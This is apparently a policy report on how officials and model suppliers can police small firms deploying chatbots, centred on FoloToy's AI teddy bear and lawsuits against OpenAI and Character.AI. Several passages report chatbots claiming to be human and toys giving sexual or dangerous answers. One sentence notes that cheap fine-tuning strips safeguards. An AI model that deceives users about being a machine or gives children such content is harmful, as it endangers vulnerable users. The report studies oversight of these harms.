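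An official can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine by asking it one question. In November 2026 the legal scholar Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. One character on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it was "quite human". A chatbot on a smaller service, Nastia, replied that it was "not quite human". These answers give an official good reason to examine any notice elsewhere on the screen, but they do not prove a breach by themselves. Such a notice may satisfy the law, and few people would believe they were talking to the real Oscar Wilde.

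### Who the cases of 2026 are against

The most prominent American cases of 2026 are against companies much bigger than FoloToy. On 14 October, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They sued under ordinary laws against deceptive and unfair practices. Their central allegation, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Eight attorneys general are unlikely to make the same effort against a firm with five employees.

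Character.AI falls somewhere in between. It was worth about $1 billion in 2023, and Kentucky's attorney general says it has more than 20 million monthly users. He sued the company and its two founders in January 2026, alleging that it marketed the service as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that some of the chatbots imitated characters from Bluey and Sesame Street, and that others called themselves therapists. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation.

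The company has since filed for bankruptcy. A state can generally continue a consumer protection case against a bankrupt company, but it can't collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky also sued the founders, so it can seek penalties from them too.

On 14 October, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of Character.AI in bankruptcy. The company had voluntarily limited what minors could do on the service, but a buyer could reverse those limits, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company also holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, which a buyer might want. Several states had been investigating the company since a wrongful-death lawsuit in 2024. If they had secured a binding order while it was solvent, they could have written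 the order to cover a buyer too, as the FTC did with Cambridge Analytica's successors.

### Breaches that existing law catches late or misses

Officials can enforce existing law fastest against faults they can establish from outside the firm. Anyone can try to register as a 12-year-old, read an advertisement and ask for the testing behind its claims, or look for a notice that the chatbot is a machine. The firm can usually correct these faults quickly, too.

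A chatbot that gives dangerous answers is much harder to deal with. Journalists' tests of what Replika said to vulnerable people prompted the Italian case, but the Garante eventually found breaches concerning the privacy policy, the legal grounds for using data and the missing age check. An age check does not protect a lonely adult in a crisis. The Garante also required Luka to let users report inappropriate answers, but in 2025 it could not tell what happened to those reports.

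A deception case can cover dangerous answers if the firm promised that its product was safe, as the states allege OpenAI did. Authorities have fewer grounds to act against a firm that rents a model, adds a character and makes no promise about safety. They could argue unfairness under Section 5, but would need evidence of actual or likely injury. Private lawsuits often come even later. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms.

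These laws rarely require a small deployer to test how its product behaves before selling it. The EU AI Act's strictest testing rules do not cover most companion chatbots. California and New York require a procedure for responding to suicidal users but do not require the firm to test whether it works, and it may stop working when the firm switches models. Until legislators require such testing, an official can run a fixed set of conversations with the chatbot, send the firm the worst answers, and ask for the firm's own test records. The reply would show whether the firm had tested anything, and the firm could no longer claim that it did not know about the problem.

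## Making the model supplier answer for its customers

Existing law often gives officials few grounds to act against a small firm that rents its AI model from another company. But thousands of these firms depend on a few suppliers, so a government could instead make the suppliers control their customers. Critics point out that a supplier may know little about the products built on its model, and that a customer it turns away can go to another supplier.

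### Who should carry the duty?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three approaches for the EU and the UK. It calls a model's maker the upstream developer and a firm that modifies someone else's model a downstream developer.

A government can regulate the downstream developers themselves. A regulator could then act directly against the firm that created a risk, and honest firms would know what the law required. But there are many of these firms. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's OpenAI service grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. The cost of complying would burden the smallest firms most, and they may also be unable to test a model properly if they can't see how it works.

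A government can instead require upstream developers to vet their customers, monitor what they do and cut off those that break the rules. These developers generally have the money and staff to do this, and several already do some of it. But they can't foresee every modification, and they might protect themselves by banning harmless ones or storing private conversations for long periods. If their controls failed, the regulator might have no power over the customer that caused the problem.

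The remaining approach adds no new duties and relies on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets injured people sue. Tort law can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, but only after someone has been hurt, and victims would struggle to prove which company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now. They also want any law on foundation models to require upstream developers to consider how customers might modify their models. If modified models still caused enough harm, direct duties on downstream developers might follow. Those duties would apply only to a firm that modified a regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the change had made it unacceptably dangerous. The firm would have to register and show that its version was safe enough.

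Williams and colleagues worry most about how cheaply a customer can undo a maker's safety work. Further training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and researchers have used it to remove safeguards while keeping most of a model's abilities. Even training on harmless data can accidentally weaken the safeguards. But they also admit that verified cases of a modification causing harm are "surprisingly scarce".

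These proposals don't cover firms that use a model without modifying it. The boundary is unclear, because their examples of modifications include changing the text instructions a model receives, which almost every small AI deployer does. Still, the direct duties they suggest probably wouldn't apply to FoloToy's talking bear. Nobody has shown that FoloToy tampered with GPT-4o's safeguards. The danger came from putting a model meant for teenagers and adults inside a soft toy.

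When firms rent their models, too, a regulator can supervise a handful of suppliers more easily than thousands of customers. The case for using suppliers is stronger here in one respect, because a rented model runs on the supplier's computers and every request passes through them. But a rule for renters would have to depend on what the product does and who uses it, and the supplier may not know either.

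### The case for binding the small firm

FoloToy knew that it was putting a chatbot in a toy, that parents would buy the toy for children, and what its advertisements promised, because it had made those decisions itself. OpenAI might have worked out some of this.

The small firm also controls parts of the product that a supplier can't easily change, such as how long a child can talk to the toy. PIRG, the consumer group that exposed the bear, tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report. A stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers, and their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A toymaker could reduce this problem by ending each conversation after a few minutes.

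A duty on the small firm also still covers the product when the firm changes models. If OpenAI alone had been responsible for the bear, its responsibility would have ended when FoloToy moved to another supplier, even if the bear's answers were no better.

Some American senators also want action against the sellers. In March 2026 they urged the FTC to investigate AI toy companies under the federal law on children's online privacy and to seek injunctions against deceptive or unfair marketing. That would be hard because there are so many products. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), cites an Amazon search for "AI toys" that returned more than 2,000 results. Many were probably duplicates or irrelevant, but the FTC took more than two years to settle with five location-data businesses.

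Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI has said toymakers are responsible for keeping children safe. R.J. Cross, a PIRG researcher, objects that suppliers with no child-safe chatbot of their own still let almost anyone build one with their models. She says they are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away."

Both sides have valid arguments, and a law could divide responsibility according to what each company knows. The small firm could be responsible for how its product behaves, whichever model it uses, and the supplier for knowing who its customers are and acting when someone shows it that one of them is causing harm.

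### What a supplier can do

A supplier's power over its customers begins with its usage policy, which lists what they may not do with the model. The policy binds customers because it forms part of the contract or the model's licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected 30 developers' policies from April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while that of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Only 21 of the 30 policies expressly banned harm to children or child sexual abuse material. The other nine developers had a less explicit contractual ground for cutting off a customer who used the model for either.

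Klyman also found that developers seldom explained how they enforced their usage policies, and that some used these policies to keep out competitors. A usage policy can therefore protect the supplier's interests as well as the public's.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, ban uses such as promoting self-harm and making intimate images of people without their consent. The text had apparently not changed a year later (ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026)). OpenAI told NPR that its rules apply to every developer using its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models (OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025)). OpenAI's *Business terms* also forbid customers to sell or transfer their API keys, the codes that identify their accounts, and let OpenAI use customers' content to enforce its policies.

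Suppliers can also help customers comply. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made safety instructions that developers can build into products for teenagers, on topics such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. It described them as a starting point, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). These instructions resemble the voluntary guidance that Williams and colleagues recommend, although a toy bear for small children needs stricter limits than a chatbot for teenagers.

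To test how suppliers check new customers, PIRG signed up as a developer with five of them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build and whether it was for minors. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) reports that PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. One of the three was Anthropic's, so asking about the product was not enough to prevent this. Google bars developers from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use them.

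Cross suggests that a supplier should at least keep a list of customers who say they are making something for children. This would cost little. A customer could lie, but the lie would give the supplier a clear reason to close the account and might give a regulator useful evidence.

OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to help prevent harm to minors. A small firm normally sends its own instructions to the model along with the user's words, so a supplier could also search for instructions that mention toys or young children. A customer who knew about the search could avoid those words. Closer monitoring would also require the supplier to examine, and perhaps store, what children say to their toys.

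A supplier can suspend a customer's account without going to court or proving a breach to anyone else. OpenAI's policy lets customers appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI, so a small firm may have no independent body to turn to unless it sues.

### FoloToy's suspension, by date

| Date | Event | Time since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | PIRG publishes its tests of the bear | None |
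| 14 November | PIRG says that OpenAI has suspended FoloToy | 1 day |
| About 24 November | FoloToy announces that sales are resuming | 11 days |
| 27 November | A reporter finds the bear on sale with a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze | 14 days |
| December 2025 | PIRG reports that the bear no longer explains how to light matches or discusses kinks | Less than 7 weeks |
| March 2026 | PIRG reports that OpenAI says FoloToy's access is still revoked | About 4 months |
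| November 2026 | PIRG reports that the bear cuts off inappropriate conversations, even long ones | About 12 months |

The suspension date comes from a PIRG statement that CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) dates to 14 November. OPB put the suspension in the following week, but a dated statement is better evidence. Either way, OpenAI acted within about a week, probably within a day. No regulator in this report stopped a firm's conduct that quickly after its exposure.

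The effect on sales was brief, and FoloToy was selling the bear again about ten days after the suspension. By 27 November its website listed the Coze chatbot, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). That listing appeared after FoloToy had announced the restart, so it doesn't show that the company had only pretended to stop selling.

FoloToy didn't need to find a new supplier to keep the bear talking, because customers could already choose a model from Mistral, a French company. PIRG had tested that version too. Landymore reported that the bear told researchers where to find knives and pills and how to light matches when it used Mistral's model, and OpenAI's suspension could not have fixed those answers.

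OpenAI may not have kept FoloToy from using its models. In March 2026 the toymaker still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, although OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, may have opened an account under another name, or may have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy. A regulator with the power to demand the account records could probably have settled the question in days.

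FoloToy's bear improved, and PIRG's later tests indicate that the improvement lasted. The suspension may have helped by making FoloToy replace GPT-4o, but FoloToy also revised its own filters under heavy publicity. Publicity was not enough to fix Alilo's bunny, which failed PIRG's tests in both 2025 and 2026 even though the company had promised a rigorous review. It is unclear whether any supplier took action against Alilo, so the comparison is only weak evidence that suspension works.

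### Is a model supplier a good enforcer?

Kraakman's first condition for making a third party act against wrongdoing is that ordinary penalties won't deter the wrongdoer. This is often true of a small AI deployer that can't pay a fine. His other conditions concern the motives of the third party, here the model supplier, and its ability to detect and stop the wrong.

OpenAI had enough reason to act once the bear was in the news, because a toy that talks about sex is bad publicity for the company whose model it uses. It had much less reason to look for such toys beforehand, since it earns money from every request its customers send. A legal duty would therefore be most useful for products that no journalist or consumer group has tested.

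A model supplier should be able to detect misuse more easily than the app stores that banned X-Mode's tracking code. The stores could not see data passing between two companies' servers, whereas a model supplier processes the conversations on its own servers. But it sees only the requests sent to its own models. If FoloToy's customers chose Mistral, OpenAI would have no record of what the bear said.

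A model supplier is weakest at stopping a practice, because a customer it cuts off can usually find another model. Suppliers could share a list of the firms they have cut off. Williams and colleagues note that refusing customers with a record of breaches would require some kind of central register. A register would make suspension much more effective, but it would also make mistakes much more damaging, because a listed firm might lose every major supplier at once. The firm should therefore be able to appeal to someone independent before other suppliers refuse it.

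Until a government creates such a system, an official can send the supplier the same test results that the official sends the small firm. The supplier would then find it hard to deny knowing about the problem, which matters under the test the FTC applied to Rytr, the AI writing service. The official should write to every supplier whose model the product offers, since a letter to OpenAI alone would not have affected the bear's Mistral version.

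### When the model is free to download

No supplier can suspend a firm that has downloaded an open-weight model. How much this matters depends on how good such models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far they trail closed models. He took the best open-weight model's score on a common index and looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it.

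On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. It scored 337 on the index, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model scored 368. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses different measures and puts the gap at about four months.

A supplier that refuses a customer the best model therefore sets that customer back by a few months at most. The effect is even smaller for many small products, which have little use for the newest model. In late 2025, for example, FoloToy sold a talking bear that ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Operators of undressing sites already use open models.

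The United States debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban would have done little about models that Chinese companies publish, and nothing about copies people had already made.

Makers of open models attach conditions to them. All 30 developers in Klyman's study had a usage policy, including the 12 that released their main model's weights. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which includes a usage policy. But the maker of a downloaded model can't see what people do with it and has no account to close. It can sue a firm that breaches the licence, if it can find the firm and thinks the case is worth the money.

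### Could hosts and model libraries take over?

Running the largest open models requires expensive specialised computers, so a small firm is likely to pay a hosting company to do it. The host then has much the same power over the firm as a closed supplier would, because it bills the firm, receives its requests and can close its account.

Some hosts are very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's own volume may have grown by August. A law that covered only the makers of models would miss a great deal of traffic that companies like Fireworks could check.

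The same customer checks and suspension rules could apply to hosts, whoever made the model. They would still miss a firm that rents bare computers and installs the model itself, because the computers' owner doesn't normally inspect what runs on them. They would also miss products whose models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer or a phone. Many image models are that small, so rules for hosts would work better for large chatbots than for undressing apps.

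A model library such as Hugging Face can instead refuse to list a model trained to undress people in photos, which would make it harder for a beginner to find. The library can't see what happens after a download or recall existing copies, and uploaders can move to another site. Removing a general model with many honest uses would also deprive the people who use it honestly. Libraries therefore seem most useful against models with an obviously harmful purpose, and an official could send them a list of those.

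### What the law asks of suppliers

The EU AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that build the model into their products. The documentation must include the maker's usage policy, but as Klyman points out, the Act doesn't require the maker to enforce that policy. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and protect them against theft. Free and open-source models are largely exempt from the documentation duty unless they are among the most powerful.

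Under these rules, the supplier gives information to the small firm. FoloToy would learn about the model's limits, but it wouldn't have to tell the supplier that it was making a toy. A short amendment could require the customer to declare the product's purpose and intended users, and the supplier to keep the declaration and show it to a regulator on request.

China already requires more of suppliers. Under rules adopted in July 2023, companies that provide generative AI services must act against users who break the law, for example by warning them, restricting their use or ending the service. Official guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including "subverting state power" and false information. A democratic government could copy the duty to suspend lawbreakers without copying the list, but suppliers under that duty would still enforce whatever bans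 the state gave them.

Liability law may soon put more pressure on suppliers in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the finished product. A component can include a digital service that the product cannot work without, which appears to cover a rented model in a talking toy. However, the component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, so a supplier could argue that its model was sound and that the mistake was using it in a toy.

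American courts have not resolved whether a model supplier is liable for harm caused by its customers' products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a wrongful-death claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component of Character.AI's chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court decided whether Google was liable.

Suppliers can try to pass such costs back to their customers. As Williams and colleagues note, a contract can require one company to cover the other's liability. That promise is worth little when the customer is a small firm with no assets, so a supplier facing real liability would have a financial reason to ask what its customers are building before selling to them.
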